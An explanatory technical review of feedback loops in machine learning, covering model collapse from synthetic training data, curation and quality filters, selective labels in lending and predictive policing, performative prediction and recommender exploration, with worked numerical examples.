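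A developer might instead discard old data and add a little fresh real data each round. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that for exponential families, a single outside example per round can prevent collapse, however many examples the model generates. With m outside examples from a distribution q in every round, the long-run probability of parameters θ is proportional to e^(−2m KL(q ‖ θ)). Simulations of up to ten million rounds confirmed the formula.

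A loop that is stable in this sense can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model estimates a Gaussian mean from M synthetic examples and m outside examples per round. Sampling adds a variance of about σ²/M each round, while the outside examples reduce the estimate's error by a fraction m/M. These effects balance when the estimate's variance is σ²/(2m), so the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true mean instead of converging to it. With one outside example per round, the model is about as accurate as an average of two real examples, even if M is a million.

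Keeping the share of real data fixed works better than keeping the amount fixed. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies diffusion models that train each round on a mix of fresh real data and the latest model's output, where α is the share of model output. When each round's error is small, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago to the current divergence from the real data is scaled by α^(2m). After ten rounds, about a millionth of that contribution remains at α = 0.5, but 12% remains at α = 0.9. If every round contributes the same error, the total settles at roughly 1.3 times one round's contribution at α = 0.5 and 5.3 times at α = 0.9, up to constants. In a test on clusters of points in ten dimensions, the distribution stayed intact over 20 rounds with 90% real data but kept spreading out with 10%.

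If the developer can tell the two kinds of data apart, it can also weight them differently. He, Xu and Cheng study the best weights in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a paper first titled "Golden ratio weighting prevents model collapse". The golden ratio appears in a simple case. Each round supplies n real examples and n synthetic ones from the last model, and the next estimate of the mean gives weight w to the real average and 1 − w to the synthetic average. In the long run, the estimate's variance V satisfies

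V = w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² (V + σ²/n).

V is smallest when w² + w = 1, so w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. V is then 0.618σ²/n, which is 38% lower than if the developer used only that round's real data. The synthetic examples help because the previous model summarises real examples from earlier rounds that the developer has since discarded. Turgeman and Tirer object that it is unrealistic to separate real from generated data in material scraped from the web.

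### When the synthetic data carry a fixed bias

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach the much more pessimistic result that as little as 1% synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training. Real labels follow the true weights w*, while synthetic labels follow w* + δ, and δ stays the same however much data the developer collects.

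With unlimited data and the same inputs in both sets, least squares finds the average of the two rules, w* + αδ. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the squared error cannot fall below

α² ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖² is the error of a model trained only on synthetic labels. At α = 0.5 the floor is a quarter of that error, at 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. "Collapse" here means that the learning curve flattens, and a small α matters only once real data would have pushed the error below a very low floor.

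In the training loops studied by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Turgeman and Tirer, synthetic examples are only as wrong as the current model, and new real data reduce that error. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the error in synthetic data never shrinks. They argue that giving synthetic data less weight cannot solve the problem unless that weight goes to zero. Their argument is compatible with the golden-ratio result, because there the model producing the synthetic data has no fixed bias.

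Real loops probably contain both kinds of error. Low-temperature sampling, selective curation and an inflexible model can each push every new generation in the same direction. Suppose that synthetic examples differ from the current model by a constant bias b. Under replacement, an error e becomes α(e + b) on average in the next round, and it settles at

αb / (1 − α).

Accumulation with equal batches leads to the same limit, but more slowly. The final error equals one round's bias at α = 0.5, nine times that at α = 0.9 and 99 times that at α = 0.99. Without new real data, the error grows as bt under replacement and roughly as b ln t under accumulation. The bound of 1.64 therefore holds only if there is no consistent bias. Such a bias could also explain why the generated faces kept getting worse under accumulation and why the CIFAR-10 model stalled at α = 0.75, though neither experiment tested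 this.

Other theoretical results also depend on the assumption that models are unbiased. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues conclude that carefully choosing the amount of synthetic data can control the drift, but they note that every model in their framework is unbiased. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), Xu, He and Cheng find that preventing collapse under pure replacement requires the sample size to grow even faster if the estimator is substantially biased.

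Dohmatob and colleagues also find that biased synthetic data can degrade larger models more than smaller ones. In their simplified networks, this trend can reverse once the model has more parameters than training examples, but the problem does not disappear. They checked the theory on GPT-2 models trained on short stories. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no such general degradation in one round of larger-scale pre-training. The type of synthetic data matters as well as its share. Mixing rephrased web text with natural text made the loss fall faster, whereas textbook-style synthetic text often made results worse.

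### Why smoothness matters

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, ask how far the finding that accumulating data can prevent collapse extends beyond Gaussians and linear regression. In their loop, only the first n examples are real. Each model generates n more, and the next model fits the entire pool by maximum likelihood.

Barzilai and Shamir prove that, with high probability, the parameters stay within about 1/√n of their true values, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, even as the real share of the pool approaches zero. The batch size needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters must not abruptly change the probabilities. The data must also determine every parameter, and any example that is possible under one setting of the parameters must be possible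 under all others. They think neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately.

They also construct a case in which accumulation fails in the second round. The true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first model fits them almost perfectly, but it also assigns a probability of about 1/(4n) to values between 2 and 3. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of its n synthetic examples lands there. If one does, a distribution in the model family with an extremely narrow spike exactly on that value gives it an enormous likelihood. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses a distribution with a spike, even though it fits the rest of the data worse, and the second model ends up far from the truth.

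This first construction uses a different model family for each batch size. In the second, a single family eventually collapses at every batch size, and the number of rounds this takes can grow as slowly with n as desired. The families in both constructions can learn the true distribution from real data, so that ability alone does not guarantee a stable loop. Barzilai and Shamir call the constructions artificial and doubt that a counterexample could exist without such abrupt changes. The practical lesson is only that a rare synthetic mistake can do great damage if the next model can fit it too closely.

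### Models that train on each other

A model trained on the web learns from the output of many other models. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network, with an arrow from each data source to every model that trains on it. Real data and models that never update count as stable sources. In each round, all the other models replace their training sets with new examples from their sources.

In this analysis, whether a model collapses depends on which models supply its training data. A model collapses if it belongs to an isolated group, meaning one that receives no data from a stable source, either directly or through other models. It also collapses if it receives data from such a group, even indirectly. For example, if three companies train models only on each other's output, and a fourth trains its model on real data plus the output of one of the three, all four models collapse. A model trained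 entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if all its sources trace back to stable ones and none of its data come from an isolated group.

The fourth company's model still accumulates unlimited error despite its real data, because it inherits a fixed fraction of the isolated models' errors, which grow without limit. But this growth can be very slow. If the isolated models' squared error grows by v each round and their output makes up 1% of the fourth model's training data, the inherited squared error grows by about 0.0001v per round and takes some 10,000 rounds to reach v. The result also assumes that every model discards its old data. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Vu and colleagues on linear regression, which suggests that models that learn from all the others can perform better while becoming more alike.

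### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of these disagreements are about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in the literature. Three describe a rise in error that is catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance goes to zero, its tail disappears, whole groups vanish or blend together, or the model starts to produce examples that the real process never would. The last is a change in the scaling law.

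The table applies three of the definitions to the mathematical examples above. "Worse than real data alone" compares each model with one trained on the same real examples but no synthetic ones.

| Loop or mixture | Error grows without limit | Worse than real data alone | Scaling law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, α = 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate, α = 1 after the first batch | No | Yes | Yes |
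| Accumulate, α = 0.75, no bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulate, α = 0.25, no bias | No | Yes | No |
| Single mixture with a fixed bias | No | Yes, with enough data | Yes |

Researchers have disagreed about the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on an accumulating pool of data, and the distance between its images and real ones doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. They concluded that accumulation only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as error that grows without limit, so they concluded from the plateau that accumulation prevents it. Wu and colleagues instead use the ratio of a model's error to that of a model trained on equally many real examples. Under accumulation with no new real data, this ratio grows without limit even though the error itself does not, because the comparison model keeps improving.

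Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the predicted forms of collapse, but they still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat. Their objection to assuming that real data is fully replaced is strong against results that depend on that assumption. It does not apply to *Strong Model Collapse*, which keeps the real data in the training set and derives the harm from a persistent bias in the rest of the data.

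## What happens when people or filters choose which outputs are kept

People who choose among a model's outputs can introduce a persistent bias of this kind. Whether that bias improves the model depends on what they favour and how long the loop runs.

### From choices to weights

Ferbach and colleagues describe a user who sees K candidates from the current model (four on Midjourney) and keeps one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. The user keeps a candidate with probability e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K candidates, so candidates with higher rewards are more likely to be kept. The next model trains on the kept outputs.

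An output's chance of surviving depends on its competitors, so the update averages over the other K − 1 candidates yⱼ, which also come from the current model:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · E[ K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + Σ e^(r(yⱼ))) ].

The expectation is the selection factor sₜ(x) from the general update. It can't exceed K, because an output can at best win every time it appears. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r over the model's outputs, and the update becomes

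pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) e^(r(x)) / E[e^r].

Each round then multiplies every output's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the total to 1.

Suppose the food-delivery assistant explains what went wrong in half of its replies and only apologises in the rest. If the reward is 0.405 higher for explanations than for apologies, each round of choosing among many candidates multiplies the odds of an explanation by e^0.405 = 1.5. Explanations make up 60% of replies after one round and 98% after ten (odds of about 58 to 1). The change is slower with only two candidates. The user picks the explanation 60% of the time when the two replies differ, but half of the initial pairs contain two replies of the same kind, so the first round raises the share only to 55%.

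The last column of the table shows the loop when half of every batch comes from a fixed set of staff replies, half of which are explanations.

| Round | Many candidates, α = 1 | Two candidates, α = 1 | Many candidates, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 59% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 59% |

With the staff replies, the share p settles where selection and real data balance:

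p = 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5p / (1 + 0.5p),

which gives about 59%. At α = 0.9 the same calculation gives 87%. The real data also set a floor. At α = 0.5, apologies can't fall below 25% of replies, which is half their share among staff replies, however much the raters dislike them.

### Rising reward and shrinking variety

With many candidates, the average of e^r rises in each round by exactly its variance divided by its mean. In the example, e^r is 1.5 for explanations and 1 for apologies, so at the start its mean is 1.25 and its variance 0.0625. The first round raises the mean by 0.05, to 1.30. Population geneticists use the same rule for the average fitness of a population under selection. For any K of 2 or more, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average rises by at least

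((K − 1) / K) · Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward among the first model's outputs.

The loop therefore keeps improving as long as its outputs differ in reward, and this improvement eventually removes those differences. The average of e^r converges to its maximum, and the variance of e^r goes to zero. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. For example, if ten replies tie for the highest reward, all ten remain in their original proportions and all other replies disappear. With finite samples, however, random drift would eventually remove nine of the ten.

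Curation can also align a model with its users' preferences. After t rounds with many candidates, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) e^(t r(x)). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t gives the same result. A company that retrains ten times on the replies its staff liked best is, in effect, doing preference training with β = 0.1, without needing to fit a reward model or record the rejected replies. (A later section covers ratings that serve directly as rewards.) A developer who runs reinforcement learning chooses β and can stop, but nobody chooses the number of rounds when curated outputs return to the training data through the web. Each round weakens the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

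The reward can also favour traits that nobody meant to select. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds, generating 50,000 images each time and keeping 2,500. In one run, selection favoured images that a classifier classified as airplanes, and airplanes came to dominate the output. In another, it favoured images of any class that the classifier was confident about. The class shares still became unequal, because the classifier's confidence varies between classes. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

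### How much real data a curated loop needs

If α is below 1/K, Ferbach and colleagues can limit how far the loop moves from real data. In bits, the divergence satisfies

KL(pₜ ‖ d) ≤ log₂[(1 − α) / (1 − αK)].

With four candidates, the bound is about 0.6 bits at α = 0.1 and 2 bits at α = 0.2, and it becomes infinite at α = 0.25. A user who chooses from more candidates can shift the model further, so the guarantee requires more real data.

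Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the analysis to raters whose tastes differ from one another and vary from one choice to the next. They prove that below the same threshold the loop has exactly one resting point and converges to it at a geometric rate. Being below the threshold is sufficient for this result but not necessary. They also prove convergence for an unlimited number of candidates under extra conditions, and the example above settles at α = 0.5 even with many candidates.

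They also show that a loop without real data is unstable in another sense, because a small change in rewards can completely change where it ends. If explanations and apologies have equal rewards, a 50/50 split lasts indefinitely. If selection instead multiplies the odds of explanations by 1.01 in each round, explanations eventually take over, although they take about 390 rounds to reach 98%. If half of every batch is real, the same advantage moves their share only to 50.25%. A company that slightly mismeasures its users' preferences can therefore tolerate the error much better if it keeps adding real data.

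### When curators disagree

Some curators may not share the users' preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. In their model, a fraction φ of curators follow a reward r̃ instead of the users' reward r. The users' average reward is still guaranteed to rise if e^r and e^r̃ have a positive covariance across the model's outputs, but not if the covariance is negative.

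The outcome depends on the fraction of malicious raters as well as the sign of the covariance, which is negative in all the following cases. Suppose honest raters favour explanations by 1.5 to 1 and malicious raters favour apologies by the same odds. With many candidates, explanations take over completely if no more than 40% of raters are malicious. They settle at 75% of replies if 45% of raters are malicious, and at half if 50% are.

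Wei and Zhang also design an attack in which the attacking company uses its own customers to learn what users want, then reverses a limited number of their recorded preferences, choosing those that make the covariance as negative as possible. The paid curators follow the altered preferences on the rival's platform. Wei and Zhang report that the attack worked on artificial and real datasets. They conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because their lower bound on the users' reward can then fall below the reward of the real data. But a low bound does not prove that harm occurs, and real data still limits how far the attackers can push the model.

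Disagreement can also arise between a model's owner and the public. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), the owner first selects outputs for training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. The long-run result depends on the outputs that each side ranks highest:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those favourites survive.
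- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's choices decide which of them remain.

Falahati and colleagues suggest that some disagreement may be necessary to preserve diversity. Their theorem gives little support for this, since partial disagreement leaves only a subset of what either side would have kept on its own. In the example with malicious raters, disagreement did preserve diversity, because both groups chose from the same candidates at the same step and each kept its own favourite.

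The owner's power depends on Falahati and colleagues' assumption that the next model copies the owner's selection, so the public's choices can influence it only through the shared pool of data. If each model instead trained only on outputs that pass both selections, with many candidates at each step, the two selections would together multiply an output's probability by the exponential of its total reward, in either order. For example, there might be three kinds of reply, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 from the owner and 0, 0.8 and 1 from the public. The second kind would then take over, although neither side ranks it first. Under the theorem, only the first kind would survive.

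Their language-model test fine-tuned GPT-2 using preferences about response length. When the owner and the public both wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges did not overlap, the average settled at around four words, although the public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's range in the second case as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only three to four fits the theory.

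They also prove that when the two sets of favourites differ, no loop of this kind can at once preserve the outputs that only one side ranks highest, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point. The theorem assumes that the share of original data goes to zero. If a fixed share of every batch is real, the outputs in that real data cannot disappear, so a developer can preserve both sides' favourites by including them there.

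### When users' preferences follow the model

Assuming that rewards are fixed is a simplification, since people can come to like what they often see. Wei and colleagues represent outputs and users' preferences as vectors of features, such as tone or topic, and define an output's reward by how well the two align. After every round, users' preferences move part of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

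Without real data, any single output can become a stable end state if its features are unique. The model then produces only that output, and users want nothing else. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that if an output starts with a large enough share and users already lean strongly toward it, its competitors disappear at a geometric rate. The proof requires a starting share above 75%, so it doesn't show that a slight early advantage is enough.

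In the main experiment, an image generator ran for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's outputs in each round, and selection was strong enough to favour airplanes even if preferences had stayed fixed. The experiment shows that the starting preference can determine the result, but it is weak evidence that drifting preferences caused one class to dominate.

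Wei and colleagues also prove that the loop has a unique equilibrium, which it reaches from any start, if

α [2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) + 4τe^(4τ)] < 1.

Here τ measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs with different rewards. Even as τ approaches zero, when users choose almost at random, the condition requires α to be below one-sixth. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiment, α must be below about one in ten billion. Yet with α = 0.1, the class shares stayed close to equal for all 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. Real loops can probably tolerate far more synthetic data than this worst-case condition allows.

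A developer can also choose which real data to add. Wei and colleagues set a target of at least 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and assigned these classes higher collection costs than the others. They compared an even mix of all ten classes with one designed to meet the target cheaply.

| Real data added | α | Cost per round | Classes that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0.5 | 41,000 | 0 of 4 |
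| Even mix | 0.2 | 65,600 | 4 of 4 |
| Designed mix | 0.67 | 44,043 | 4 of 4 |

The designed mix met the target at about two-thirds the cost of the even mix that also met it, and it used less real data.

### Quality filters for pre-training text

Real data can preserve variety only if they contain it. Developers filter human writing too before they train on it, often with a classifier that scores each page for quality. The classifier plays the same role as a reward, but it applies to real and synthetic text alike. (Filters that check whether an output is correct come in a later section.)

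*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose writing these filters keep, using 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each site has a page about its creators, and the researchers ran ten filters on a sample page from each site. One was a copy of GPT-3's quality filter, which favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. When the researchers kept only the tenth of pages that this filter scored highest, they kept 38% of the pages from news correspondents' websites. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites. A filter that ignored occupation would have given about 10% in both cases.

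A page's topic explained much of the pattern. Filters trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia alone favoured research, film and music. The five model-based quality filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages associated with less prestigious occupations. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) had already found that GPT-3's filter favoured writers from urban areas and from places with better education and more expensive homes. But the filters do not always favour the more powerful. Nearly every filter scored individuals higher than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. They also found no significant relation between a country's economic output and the scores of its pages.

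Filters can also disproportionately remove text written in certain dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. An automatic classifier labelled 0.03% of a sample from FineWeb, a large web collection, as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps the pages that another classifier rates as educational. These figures are rough, because when native speakers checked texts that the classifier had flagged in another collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a good filter should remove.

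Developers use these filters because they can produce a better model with the same amount of computing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that the benefit comes from removing bad pages, and that the remaining text does not closely resemble the high-quality examples the classifier trained on. With one such set of examples, the classifier had learned to prefer short texts. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that with enough computing, up to about 10³⁰ operations, unfiltered Common Crawl would produce better models than any of the filters it tested. The paper's data are from before 2023 and probably contain little AI-generated text, so the projection may not hold for today's web.

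A quality filter's biases can also change α. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation, not the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by more than 0.4. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas. After rewriting, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages that had originally scored 2 or lower met the usual threshold of 3, depending on the classifier.

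Some of the error came from the language model whose ratings the FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to predict. On 100 documents, that model's ratings averaged 0.77 points higher than human annotators'. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these documents because their scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

The rewritten pages were synthetic, and the filters scored them higher than the human originals. The experiment can't show whether human writing in the same style would have scored equally well. Either way, filtering raises the synthetic share of the training data if models write in that style more often than people do. Suppose 20% of a web crawl is synthetic, and a filter that wasn't meant to favour model text keeps 15% of the synthetic pages but only 8% of the human ones. The training set is then about 32% synthetic.

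## When a model decides which cases are observed

Filters and raters choose among outputs that already exist, but a model that makes decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. A lender sees repayments only on the loans it grants, a video site learns whether viewers like a video only by showing it to them, and police officers discover incidents only where they patrol. Each record of these outcomes may be correct, yet the records together can misrepresent the population.

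Researchers call outcomes selective labels when an earlier decision determines whether they are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime only if the judge releases that person, so a risk model trained on past cases can learn outcomes only from the people judges chose to release.

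The missing outcomes can leave a lot unknown. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants, and 5% of those default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3.5% (if every rejected applicant would have repaid) to 33.5% (if none would have). More data on approved applicants does not narrow this range.

Retraining can make a mistake permanent, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). In their example, 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, and all of them would have the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The model has a single nonnegative weight. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it equally for the large one. If the lender could train on everyone, the best weight would be zero and it would approve everyone. But if it starts with any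 positive weight, it approves only the small group. They all repay, so retraining on them alone raises the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting the 90%. The example is artificial because the model cannot rate the groups separately. A more flexible model would not have to lower its prediction for the large group, but it would still have no data about it.

### Two areas and one patrol

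*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area. The proportions of the colours represent past incident records. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of that colour. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to the true incident rates.

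Suppose a visit to either area has a 10% chance of turning up an incident. If area A has 60% of the balls, it gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. On average, the new records therefore preserve the urn's existing split, and the department never learns that the two areas have the same incident rate. Chance moves the split early on, but the split settles as the urn fills. Ensign and colleagues show that area A's long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 and 40, area A ends up with about 60% of patrols, give or take 5 percentage points.

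Now suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. The odds that a new record comes from B are 1.1 times B's odds in the urn, so the chance that a new record comes from B is always higher than B's current share. That share converges to 100% with probability 1. Patrols allocated in proportion to these rates would give B only 52.4%.

The theorem does not cover how long this takes, and with such similar rates it takes extremely long. Ignoring chance, the number of A balls grows as the number of B balls to the power 10/11. If the urn starts with ten of each, B reaches 60% of patrols only after about 37 years of daily visits. Early luck would matter far more than the difference in rates. The runaway is faster when the rates differ more or when the department discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave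 each ball a 1% daily chance of disappearing. The busier area's share of patrols converged to 100%, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

Residents' reports do not depend on where the officer goes, so including them moves the urn closer to the true rates. If reports are accurate and count as much as discoveries, the urn's equations give B 53.6% of patrols in the first example, and the busier Oakland area about 60%. This removes most of the error, but only because the model assumes that residents of both areas report incidents equally reliably.

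The correction is to discount incidents found where a patrol was already likely. After a discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if that ball belongs to the other area. Suppose the two areas have equal rates of 10% but A gets 90% of patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer discovers about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, which leaves nine from each. In general, if x is A's share of patrols and λ is the incident rate, the daily chances of a new record are

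A: x λ_A (1 − x)  B: (1 − x) λ_B x.

The patrol shares cancel in the ratio, so new records arrive in proportion to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the records fed into a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Its predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio but remained noisy. The correction discards much of the accurate data, 82 of 100 records in the example.

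Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated the loop in more detail in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest, over 300 simulated days in eight settings. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol was on average more accurate and fairer, but its bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the comparison. In some settings the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier simulation of Oakland had found that minority and low-income areas received more. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the local records. All these studies are simulations. Semsar and colleagues note that a field trial of a similar algorithm found no significant racial differences in arrests, but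 that trial did not examine long-term use.

### When predictions change outcomes

In the urn model, patrols change which incidents enter the records but not how many occur. A prediction can also change the outcome itself, as when a lender charges a higher interest rate because it predicts default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and study when repeated retraining converges.

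Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The data are ε-sensitive to the model if, for any two sets of parameters,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. In each round, the developer picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on data from the previous model. Two properties of the loss matter. It must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere (strong convexity), and its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in the data or the parameters (smoothness). Retraining then multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most εβ/γ, so it converges whenever

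ε < γ/β.

If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance by a factor of about a thousand. For each of these conditions, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which the condition fails and retraining never settles.

The resting point is performatively stable, meaning the model is the best one for the data it produces, though another model might do better on the data that it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of customer, X = 1 and X = −1, and the model predicts that a customer will reorder with probability ½ + θX. The prediction affects how the company treats the customer, so the true probability also depends on θ and is ½ + 0.1X + 0.25θX. Retraining sets the next θ to 0.1 + 0.25θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, and eventually converges to 0.133. At that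 point the model predicts a 63.3% chance of reordering for customers with X = 1, and 63.3% of them reorder.

Yet the average squared error is lower at θ = 0.2 (0.2300) than at this stable point (0.2322). At θ = 0.2, the model predicts that 70% will reorder and only 65% do, but the more extreme prediction also makes customers' behaviour easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining would undo this gain because it treats the current data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. "Optimal" here means only that prediction error is lowest. A lender could reduce its error by making risky borrowers' defaults more certain, which would be worse for the borrowers.

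Thresholds violate the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can change the decision. Suppose the food-delivery company gives an order priority if its predicted chance of being late is above 50%, and that priority orders always arrive on time while all others are late. If the company retrains only on the latest round, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1. If it keeps all earlier data and predicts their average, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5.

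Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general version of this result for learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among the successive models such a method produces, the mixture is stable however strongly the data respond. A single stable model may not exist, or may be very hard to compute. Stability does not guarantee good outcomes, and in the delivery example half of the orders still arrive late.

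Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. Suppose a video's watch time is s + bf, where s reflects its quality, f is the predicted watch time and b is the effect of promoting videos with high predictions. With b = 2 and s = 10, retraining from zero gives predictions of 10, 30, 70 and so on. A penalty of strength δ on large predictions changes the update to

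next f = (s + bf) / (1 + δ).

With δ = 3, the prediction settles at 5, and for a video with s = 5 it settles at 2.5. Both predictions are wrong, but they rank the videos correctly because promotion helps both equally. If b were 3.5 for the weaker video, its prediction would settle at 10 and it would rank above the better one. Hardt's proof also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, so it does not cover a lender that never approves some kinds of applicants.

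### Videos that nobody sees

A recommender system trained on clicks has little evidence about new or obscure items, so it rarely shows them and gathers little more evidence about them. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary test that splits only the users would fail because both groups draw on the same videos, so a video that one group discovers can spread to the other. The experiment therefore split the videos as well, giving each group of users its own share. One group received the normal recommendations, while the other had some slots reserved for new and little-watched videos.

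Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost access to the reserved slots and had to compete normally. After three months, the exploring group had about 50% more videos that received over 10,000 further positive interactions. The gain was similar at thresholds of one million and ten million, so the normal system had been missing potential hits as well as niche videos.

The benefit to users is harder to measure, since showing uncertain items often reduces engagement at first. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid random parts of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the loss of discoverable videos, which is indirect evidence that a larger collection would help users. *PIE* (2023) separates the harm of exploration from its benefit in another live test. One group saw exploratory videos but had a recommender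 that did not learn from the responses, while another saw no exploratory videos but had a recommender that learned from exploration.

The loop can reduce diversity across a population without narrowing what each person sees. In a simulation based on Amazon purchases, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that individuals bought a wider variety of products over time, but their combined purchases became concentrated on a few popular items.

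### Asking for labels where the model is unsure

In active learning, a developer with a limited labelling budget has people label the examples that should teach the model most, often those it is least certain about. Even if all the labels are correct, hard and unusual cases are overrepresented. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) corrected for this by giving more weight to examples that were unlikely to be chosen. This removed the bias in the estimated error and improved linear regression, but made neural networks that classify handwritten digits slightly worse.

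Farquhar and colleagues explain this with two opposing biases. Choosing hard examples makes the average loss on the labelled set too high, while overfitting makes it too low. For the neural networks, the two biases partly cancelled out, so removing one left the other without that offset. They recommend the correction mainly for simple models and for evaluation, where overfitting is not an issue.

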